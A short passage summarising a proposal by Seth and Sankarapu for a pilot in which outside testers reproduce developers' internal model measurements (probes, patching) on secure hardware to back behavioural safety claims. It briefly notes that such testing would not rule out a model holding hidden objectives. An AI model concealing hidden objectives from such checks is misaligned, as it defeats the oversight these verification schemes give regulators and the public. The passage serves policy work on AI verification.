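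Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an outside tester repeats the developer's internal measurements on secure hardware, without being able to copy the model. An independent body would set minimum standards beforehand, and the tester would publish the result even if it could not reproduce the measurements. They think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching of the largest models is not yet feasible.

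The pilot would test claims such as "the model reliably refuses detailed requests for help making a biological weapon". Such a claim needs a yes-or-no test on examples that the outside tester controls. This is a reasonable place to start, but the claim is limited to behaviour, with internal measurements as extra support. The pilot would not verify that the model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu propose that governments narrow the claims they ask companies to support if outsiders can't reliably reproduce the internal evidence.
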